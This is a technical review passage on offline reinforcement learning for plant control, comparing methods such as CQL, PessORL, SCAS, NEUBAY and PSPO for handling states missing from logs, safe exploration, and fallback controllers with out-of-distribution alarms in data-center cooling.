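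On a small testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit, Zhan and colleagues found that the controller saved less energy without the symmetry term. They did not test it without the behavior penalty, which discourages departures from logged actions, so how much the penalty contributed is unknown. In some versions they gave the penalty less weight than usual, with $\alpha$ between 2.5 and 10, and the controller saved more energy at moderately higher values. The symmetry term and the graph network may have made larger departures from the log safe enough to be useful, but only a run without the behavior penalty could show whether the controller still needed it.

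On the same testbed, CQL performed poorly at keeping the air below the limit of 22°C. Its penalty depends on how unusual an action is, but an ordinary fan speed can still be too low for a heavy server load. Zhan and colleagues instead included temperature in the reward. For each sensor, they subtracted a multiple of $\ln(1+e^{T-\rho})$, where $T$ is the temperature and $\rho$ is the limit. In the working data center, where the limit was 25°C, this expression is 0.05 at 22°C, 0.31 at 24°C and 2.1 at 27°C, so the temperature penalty starts to rise before the air reaches the limit. On the testbed, their method had no violations even with the default weight on this term.

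Several other protections did not depend on learning. The data center controller applied the average of its last five outputs, so a single abnormal output could move a fan only a fifth of the way to the setting it specified. Engineers inspected the policy's recommendations before letting it control anything, and in the early stages most of the cooling units still ran on PID control. Luo and colleagues set explicit limits on actions and comfort, and at the coal plants running DeepThermal, human operators made every change. A good safety record under these conditions reflects the policy and its safeguards together, and no trial measured the learned policy's contribution separately.

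### What a trial without violations can show

Zhan and colleagues reported no violations of temperature or operating limits in more than 2,000 hours. If violations happen at random at a steady rate of $r$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in 2,000 hours is $e^{-2000r}$, which is 5% when $r$ is about 3/2,000, or 13 violations a year. The trial therefore rules out rates above about one violation a month with 95% confidence, but only under similar conditions.

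The PID controller also kept the air below 25°C during its two weeks in the comparison, so the lack of violations doesn't show that either controller is safer. The distance from the limit is more informative because every reading contributes to it. The learned controller kept the cold air well below the limit while using less energy, which is good evidence that it works on ordinary days.

A trial may not contain any rare states. Suppose a plant loses a chiller on a very hot day once every two years on average. A 2,000-hour trial has about an 11% chance of including such a day. Even if it does and the controller copes, the controller could still fail on most such days. To show with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one in ten, an operator would need to see it handle 29 in a row, which would take 58 years on average.

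Running the trial in many buildings at once would shorten the wait for rare states, but only if the plants and controllers were similar enough to pool the results. The alternative is to create rare states deliberately. Researchers could replay recorded faults in the grid-protection study, and Agarwal and colleagues could run a controller on the wrong kind of network without disrupting users' calls. Zhan and colleagues had full control of their testbed and varied its server load between 4.9 and 8 kW. They didn't report a test with a failed fan or a broken sensor, although such a test would be much safer there than in a room of customers' servers.

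## Handling states outside the logs

A penalty on untried actions gives a controller little dependable guidance in states missing from its log. Researchers have tried to address this by penalizing unfamiliar states too, by training the policy to return to familiar ones, and by letting the policy adapt to what it observes. An operator can also leave the policy unchanged, monitor for unfamiliar states, and switch to a fallback controller when the plant enters one. Which response helps depends largely on whether the controller can undo whatever put the plant in the new state.

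### Penalizing unfamiliar states

Li, Tang and colleagues extended CQL from actions to states. Their method, PessORL, keeps CQL's penalty and the squared error of the backups, and adds a term for states to the training loss:

$$\varepsilon\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim d_\phi,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal B,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

The distribution $d_\phi$ puts more probability on states far from the log $\mathcal B$, and $\varepsilon$ sets the term's weight. Training therefore lowers the policy's value in unfamiliar states and raises it in logged ones.

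PessORL finds unfamiliar states by training an ensemble of models to predict the next state and measuring how much they disagree at a set of sampled states. Each state's share of the penalty is proportional to its disagreement times $e^{V(s)}$, where $V(s)$ is the state's current estimated value. If two states have equal disagreement and values of 10 and 12, the second receives 88% of their combined penalty. States with low values receive little of the penalty, so the disagreement doesn't have to be accurate for them.

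The method comes with a lower bound. Let $d(s)$ be a state's share of the log, $\alpha$ the weight of CQL's penalty, and $D(s)$ the measure from CQL's theory of how far the policy departs from the operator. The learned value of every state is at most its true value if

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\;\le\;\min_s\;\frac{D(s)}{D(s)+1}\cdot\frac{d(s)}{|d_\phi(s)-d(s)|}.$$

The proof assumes that the learner has the exact rewards and transition probabilities of the whole plant, but a log doesn't contain these for unvisited states. The theorem's condition also allows no penalty on an unvisited state, because $d(s)=0$ makes the right-hand side zero. Strictly, then, the theorem covers rarely visited states, not unvisited ones, much as CQL's theorem covers rare actions. Lowering the value of an unvisited state can't break a lower bound, but a bound that holds because the estimate can fall without limit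 is uninformative.

A second theorem shows that unfamiliar states have lower values on average than logged ones if $\varepsilon$ is large enough. The first theorem limits $\varepsilon$ relative to $\alpha$, so meeting both conditions may also require a heavy CQL penalty.

Li and colleagues tested PessORL in two simulated mazes. The log held about 1,000 expert runs, all from the same starting point to the same goal, and the tests started the agent at random points. PessORL did better than CQL, BEAR and imitation learning in both mazes. The tests did cover unfamiliar starting states, but the conditions were favorable because an agent in a maze can usually get back to a logged route.

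On 16 datasets from simulated walking and running robots, PessORL averaged 61.6 against CQL's 55.1 and scored higher on all but one. But plain imitation beat it on four of the eight datasets that contained expert runs. The researchers attribute this to penalties that pushed the values too low. They also warn that the disagreement measure may be imprecise when the state has many readings, as in a cooling plant with 50 sensors.

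Assigning a low value to an unfamiliar state can discourage a policy from taking actions that lead there. It helps less once the plant is already in that state, because the controller then needs a ranking of the available actions. PessORL has no logged action there whose value it can raise and no backup that starts from that state. For continuous actions, it also updates the policy only at logged states. Recovery therefore depends on the networks happening to generalize well.

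### Training the policy to return

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, train the policy itself in states near the log. Their method, SCAS, takes a logged step from $s$ to $s'$ and adds random noise to $s$, which gives a nearby state $\hat s$ that the log may not contain. A learned model $M$ predicts where the policy's action would lead from $\hat s$. Training then adjusts the policy so that this prediction lands close to $s'$:

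$$\max_\pi\;(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb E\Big[e^{\alpha(V(s')-V(s))}\,\big\|M(\hat s,\pi(\hat s))-s'\big\|^2\Big].$$

The exponential gives more weight to logged steps that led to a better state, which steers the policy toward familiar states that are also good. The method did worse without this preference ($\alpha=0$). In a plant, $V$ also rises when the weather cools, so some of the extra weight would go to steps where the weather, not the action, improved the state.

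The same term discourages untried actions. With no noise, the policy can best reproduce the logged next state by taking a logged action. Mao and colleagues prove that the best policy under the exact form of the term uses only logged actions. Two earlier state-correction methods had relied on CQL's penalty to discourage untried actions. Without that penalty, their Q-values diverged on Hopper, while SCAS's Q-values stayed close to the actual returns.

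SCAS scored 810 points in total over 12 robot datasets, against 719 for IQL and 709 for CQL, with the same settings throughout. Hopper, a robot that falls over easily, accounts for 85 of the 91 points between SCAS and IQL. On AntMaze, SCAS scored 411 in total and IQL scored 392.

In the most relevant test, the researchers disturbed the robots by adding random noise to the policy's actions for up to 40 steps of each run, on three Hopper datasets and one from Walker2d. SCAS scored higher than CQL and TD3+BC at every level of disturbance, and its score fell less as the disturbance grew. But the noise acted through the robot's own motors, so the robot could use those same motors to correct for it.

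*Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ada, Oztop and Ugur, 2024) introduces SRDP, a method meant to make the policy act sensibly in an unfamiliar state without steering the system back to familiar ones. It uses a *diffusion policy*, which starts from a random action and removes the randomness in steps until a plausible action remains. The researchers noticed that such a policy can learn the overall mix of logged actions and then ignore the state when it is new. SRDP therefore makes the network also reconstruct the state from the same internal signals that produce the action, so that it can no longer discard the state's details.

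In a toy problem, the right action depended on which quarter of a square the state was in. The training states came from a patch at the center that covered 0.25% of the area. State Reconstruction for Diffusion Policies (SRDP) chose the right actions for each quarter across most of the square, while an ordinary diffusion policy mixed actions from different quarters. On a real robot arm with a similar task, the mismatch with the correct actions was 0.07 for SRDP and 0.27 to 0.28 without state reconstruction.

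The researchers also used an existing maze log that lacks data from three regions, including the one around the goal. On this log, SRDP scored 35.0 and the ordinary diffusion policy scored 13.1, but the standard deviations over five runs were 28.2 and 15.3. The two scored almost the same on standard data from running robots, where little was missing.

The toy problem is easier than controlling a plant because its small patch included part of all four quarters, and the rule for each quarter stayed the same out to the edge of the square. In a cooling plant, a rule that held on every logged day can fail when the chillers run out of capacity. SRDP could help a policy distinguish 104°F from 90°F, but the log would still contain no evidence of what to do at 104°F.

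### When the controller cannot undo the change

SCAS assumes that some action leads back toward the states in the log. If a controller has let the water get too warm, lowering the setpoint will probably do that. But if hot weather or a broken chiller took the system outside the log, changing the setpoint won't remove the cause.

Suppose a logged step starts and ends at 90°F outdoors with rooms at 74°F. The noise turns its starting state into 95°F outdoors and 76°F in the rooms. The model predicts that 44°F water would bring the rooms to 75.5°F by the next step and 42°F water to 75°F. In both cases it stays 95°F outside. Leaving out the value weight, the squared distances from the logged next state are

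$$(95-90)^2+(75.5-74)^2=27.25 \quad\text{and}\quad (95-90)^2+(75-74)^2=26.$$

The weather adds 25 to both, so only the room temperature affects the choice, and the policy learns to use colder water. The policy can't return the whole plant to a state in the log, but it learns to return the part it controls. That may be the right response when the weather is mildly hotter than any in the log.

Returning to the logged states can be the wrong response after a fault. With one of two chillers out of service, a policy that tries to restore the usual 44°F water may drive the remaining chiller to its limit and trip it. It might be better to accept 50°F water, or to stop cooling part of the building so that the rest stays cool. SCAS would not learn this, because its model $M$ comes from a log in which both chillers worked.

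Small random noise also simulates breakdowns poorly. It can turn 90°F into 93°F, but a chiller is either available or not. Mao and colleagues designed SCAS for continuous control and expect discrete settings to need a different way of perturbing states. For a plant, an engineer could mark a chiller as failed in copies of logged rows, but would then need a model that predicts correctly with the chiller off. Building that model requires knowledge from outside the log, such as the chiller's rated capacity.

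### Adapting to what the plant does

A log is usually compatible with many different plants. Several models can match every recorded step and still disagree about the 104°F afternoon. Pessimistic methods prepare for the worst of these models, or something close to it. A *Bayesian* method gives each model a probability and trains the policy to do well on average across them:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{M\sim P(M\mid\mathcal B)}\big[J(\pi,M)\big],$$

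where $J(\pi,M)$ is the policy's expected total reward in model $M$. The policy also receives the history $h$ of recent states, actions and rewards. During training it meets a different model in each simulated run, so it learns to use the history to work out which one it is in. In effect, it applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(M\mid\mathcal B,h)\;\propto\;P(M\mid\mathcal B)\,P(h\mid M,\mathcal B).$$

Suppose a chiller fails and two models are equally likely. The remaining chiller can hold the water at 44°F in the first model but not in the second. Ten minutes later the water reads 47°F, which has a probability of 5% under the first model and 40% under the second. The probability of the second model rises from 50% to 0.40/(0.05 + 0.40), or 89%, and the policy can start cutting the load. An ordinary policy uses only the current readings, so it can't distinguish water that is warming despite full cooling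 from water that is warming because somebody has just raised the setpoint.

This works only if one of the models allows for a weak chiller. If every network in an ensemble predicts 44°F water, as in the earlier example of a shared error, no reading can shift the probability toward a weak-chiller model, because the ensemble doesn't contain one.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the approach with a choice between two actions. The log contains only the first, which gives an average reward of 0.5. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, a learner always takes the first action. The Bayesian learner tries the other one a few times and keeps whichever turns out better. Over 100 decisions, ten trials of an action with a reward of 0.2 would lower the average from 0.50 to 0.47, while an action with a reward of 0.8 would raise it to 0.80. The trials carry little risk because a bad result reduces the total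 reward slightly and changes nothing else.

Their full method, NEUBAY, appeared in December 2025. It trains 100 models and draws one for each simulated run. It has no uncertainty penalty, and the long runs described earlier keep the values from inflating. Each run continues until the models disagree more than they do on any logged step. When the researchers ended runs sooner, at the 90th percentile of disagreement on logged steps, the values became inflated and the average score on 12 robot datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5 as a result.

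NEUBAY was competitive on those 12 datasets, where the best pessimistic method averaged 83.6, but fell well behind on AntMaze, with 28.8 against 64.9. Its results across all 33 datasets depended on the kind of data.

| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

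Most infrastructure logs belong in the last row. Restoring a penalty sometimes helped on the datasets in that row. It raised the score on one narrow Hopper dataset from 54.2 to 105.8, but on others it made little difference or lowered the score. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

These scores are also weak evidence about adaptation, because each test used the same robot that had produced the log. A version of NEUBAY without memory scored 75.8 on the 12 robot datasets, slightly below the full version's 80.1, and did slightly better than the full version on a second group of nine. Memory made a large difference only in AntMaze. The simulated runs also stop where disagreement exceeds anything in the log, so the policy gets little practice in the states where it would most need to adapt when controlling a plant.

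*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses no uncertainty penalty. Its method, PSPO, trains ten models and updates their probabilities as the policy improves. Let $F(M)$ be the average squared gap between the current Q-values and the backup targets that model $M$ produces. Starting from equal probabilities, PSPO gives each model a weight proportional to $e^{-\beta F(M)}$ and draws simulated steps from the models according to these weights.

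PSPO scored an average of 91.2 on 18 robot datasets, compared with 88.2 for the best alternative and 73.7 for CQL. It also earned more than IQL, MOPO and COMBO in a simulated currency-selling task. The log for that task consisted mostly of doing nothing, which is closer to how an operator usually behaves.

PSPO drops one form of pessimism but still penalizes departures from the behavior policy, although Lin and colleagues call it "pessimism-free". Removing that penalty lowered scores on expert data by 20% to 79%. PSPO's model weights also measure agreement with the current Q-values rather than evidence about the plant, and on HalfCheetah they left the equivalent of only one or two of the ten models in use. The weights are fixed after training, and the plant runs an ordinary policy network, which cannot reweight the models when a chiller fails.

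Ni, Jain and colleagues make the broadest case for adaptation in a September 2026 position paper, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that if a policy will keep learning after deployment, offline training should prepare it to do so. Such a policy needs to remember what has happened, sometimes try uncertain actions, and correct itself when they fail. They point out that pessimistic training rarely covers unfamiliar states, so policies can be brittle there. A policy that gives almost no probability to an untried action may also take a very long time to learn that the action is good.

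Their argument is conditional, and they accept that some pessimism may remain necessary, especially when the stakes are high. They also acknowledge that few benchmarks measure whether an offline policy improves with experience, and propose scoring policies over several successive runs. That suits a robot that can try again in a minute, but if a plant loses a chiller on a very hot day only once every two years, its policy has one attempt and must adapt that afternoon.

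### The cost of learning on live equipment

A controller can adapt through memory with almost no added risk. For example, if it reads the water temperature every five minutes, it can detect that a chiller is underperforming without running an experiment. Risk arises when it deliberately tries an action whose outcome is uncertain.

Suppose the plant is running on one chiller, and warmer water might save 100 kWh over the afternoon, worth \$12 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. If trying it could trip the chiller, and a trip costs \$10,000 in lost cooling and repairs, the trial is worthwhile only if the chance of a trip is below about 0.12%. A Bayesian policy would weigh this correctly if its models gave the right probability. But if each of 100 equally likely models predicts either a trip or no trip, the ensemble can't represent any probability between zero and 1%, the range where rare, expensive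 failures fall.

An operator can reduce the risk by experimenting near familiar conditions on ordinary days. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, train a policy that does this while its weights stay fixed, so engineers can test its behavior before it touches the real system. Let $U(s)$ be the uncertainty at state $s$ and $U_{\text{mid}}$ the level the designer is willing to accept. Each step from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra reward:

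$$\begin{aligned}
r' ={} &\tanh\big(U_{\text{mid}}-U(s)\big)\,\big\langle\nabla U(s),\,s'-s\big\rangle\\
&+\Big(1-\big|\tanh(U(s)-U_{\text{mid}})\big|\Big)\,\big\langle W\,\nabla U(s),\,s'-s\big\rangle.
\end{aligned}$$

The gradient $\nabla U(s)$ points where uncertainty rises fastest, and the angle brackets measure how far the step goes in that direction. The first line rewards steps toward greater uncertainty below the accepted level, but the sign flips above that level, so the reward then favors steps back toward lower uncertainty. The matrix $W$ in the second line rotates the direction by a right angle, which rewards movement along the boundary. When the researchers instead rewarded the policy just for being near the boundary, it went to one spot and stayed there, repeatedly collecting almost the same data.

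In a two-dimensional navigation task, the full reward produced a policy that circled the uncertain region, rarely entered it, and then went on to its goal. The researchers supplied the uncertainty function as an exact formula, so the test doesn't show what happens when $U$ is wrong. With more than two dimensions, the region's boundary also has many directions to move along (it has 49 dimensions for a plant with 50 readings), and a policy could keep circling through a small part of it.

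*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) combines the two approaches by starting from a pessimistic policy and adding safe online learning. Its theory assumes that the starting policy is safe. An operator can check this in familiar states, and the combination looks sensible for gradually widening the range of states in a plant's log. However, the assumption is in doubt for states outside the log.

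Exploration of this kind can add data on untried setpoints and the states they lead to. However, the controller can't cause weather conditions such as a heat wave, or most breakdowns, so it can't collect data on them by exploring.

### Handing control to a fallback

Operators can't train a policy for every state, but they can try to detect when the plant enters a new one. If the model ensemble keeps running alongside the policy, a fallback can take over whenever the models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. Luo and colleagues tested a commercial cooling controller that could similarly revert to its original rules.

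Suppose a year contains 105,000 familiar five-minute steps and 120 unfamiliar ones, with the unfamiliar steps totaling ten hours. At some threshold, the alarm sounds on 1% of the familiar steps and 80% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Steps | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (105,000) | 1,050 | 103,950 |
| Unfamiliar (120) | 96 | 24 |

Only about one alarm in twelve is real, but the false alarms may cost little. If the learned controller normally saves 3 kWh per step, they lose 3,150 kWh of savings a year, worth \$378 and equal to 1% of the total. The 24 misses add up to two hours in which the policy extrapolates and no one is warned.

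Since false alarms cost so little here, the operator should consider lowering the threshold. Suppose this raises the false-alarm rate to 5% and catches 95% of the unfamiliar steps. The extra 4,200 false alarms cost \$1,512, and the misses fall from 24 to 6. The change is worthwhile if avoiding a missed step is worth more than \$84, which could well be true in a plant where a trip costs \$10,000. The calculation changes if the fallback performs badly in ordinary conditions, or if every alarm pages an engineer.

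The 80% figure can mislead because misses aren't independent. The ten hours might consist of an eight-hour heat wave that the signal detects completely and a two-hour chiller failure that it misses completely. The chiller failure is the earlier example in which all the networks wrongly predict 44°F water. Detecting it requires a second alarm that triggers when measurements differ greatly from predictions, which means that either the plant or the sensor has changed. This alarm comes one step late, which is acceptable for controlling a building but too slow for a protective relay.

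The operator can measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary held-out logs. Measuring the miss rate requires examples of unfamiliar states, which the log lacks. As a partial substitute, the operator can remove the hottest two weeks, or every day with a chiller switched off, train the ensemble on the rest, and check whether the alarm sounds on the removed days. Roknilamouki and colleagues similarly recommend calibrating uncertainty scores for each task, for example with prediction errors on held-out data plus a safety margin.

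An alarm for states outside the logs helps only if the system has a good fallback. In the video-call trial, calls on networks missing from the logs froze far more often under the learned controller than under Google's old rules. Those rules react to measured delays and losses on any network, so handing control back to them would probably have prevented most of the freezes.

A building's old control rules may not be robust in states outside the logs. For example, the logs have no record of a fixed 44°F setpoint on a 104°F afternoon with only one chiller, so switching to it from the learned policy's action replaces one untested action with another. Any advantage the setpoint has comes from the engineers who designed the plant around it, so someone has to check that their assumptions still hold with a chiller missing.

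The fallback also has to start from whatever state the learned controller has left the plant in. If the water has been at 50°F for hours, the air is already humid, and a sudden switch to 44°F demands a burst of cooling that the equipment may not have the capacity to supply. Lowering the setpoint by half a degree every five minutes would spread the change over an hour. Switching back too soon creates the same problem in reverse, so the learned controller should resume only after the alarm has been off for a while. If a broken sensor caused the alarm, a fallback that relies on the same sensor will fail too.

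Some states require actions other than changing a setpoint. If only one chiller is still running on a 104°F day, the plant may need to start a reserve machine, or stop cooling the lobby to protect a server room. A fallback can do this only if someone has written the rule in advance and given the fallback control of the necessary valves. Otherwise, the alarm has to reach an operator in time to act.
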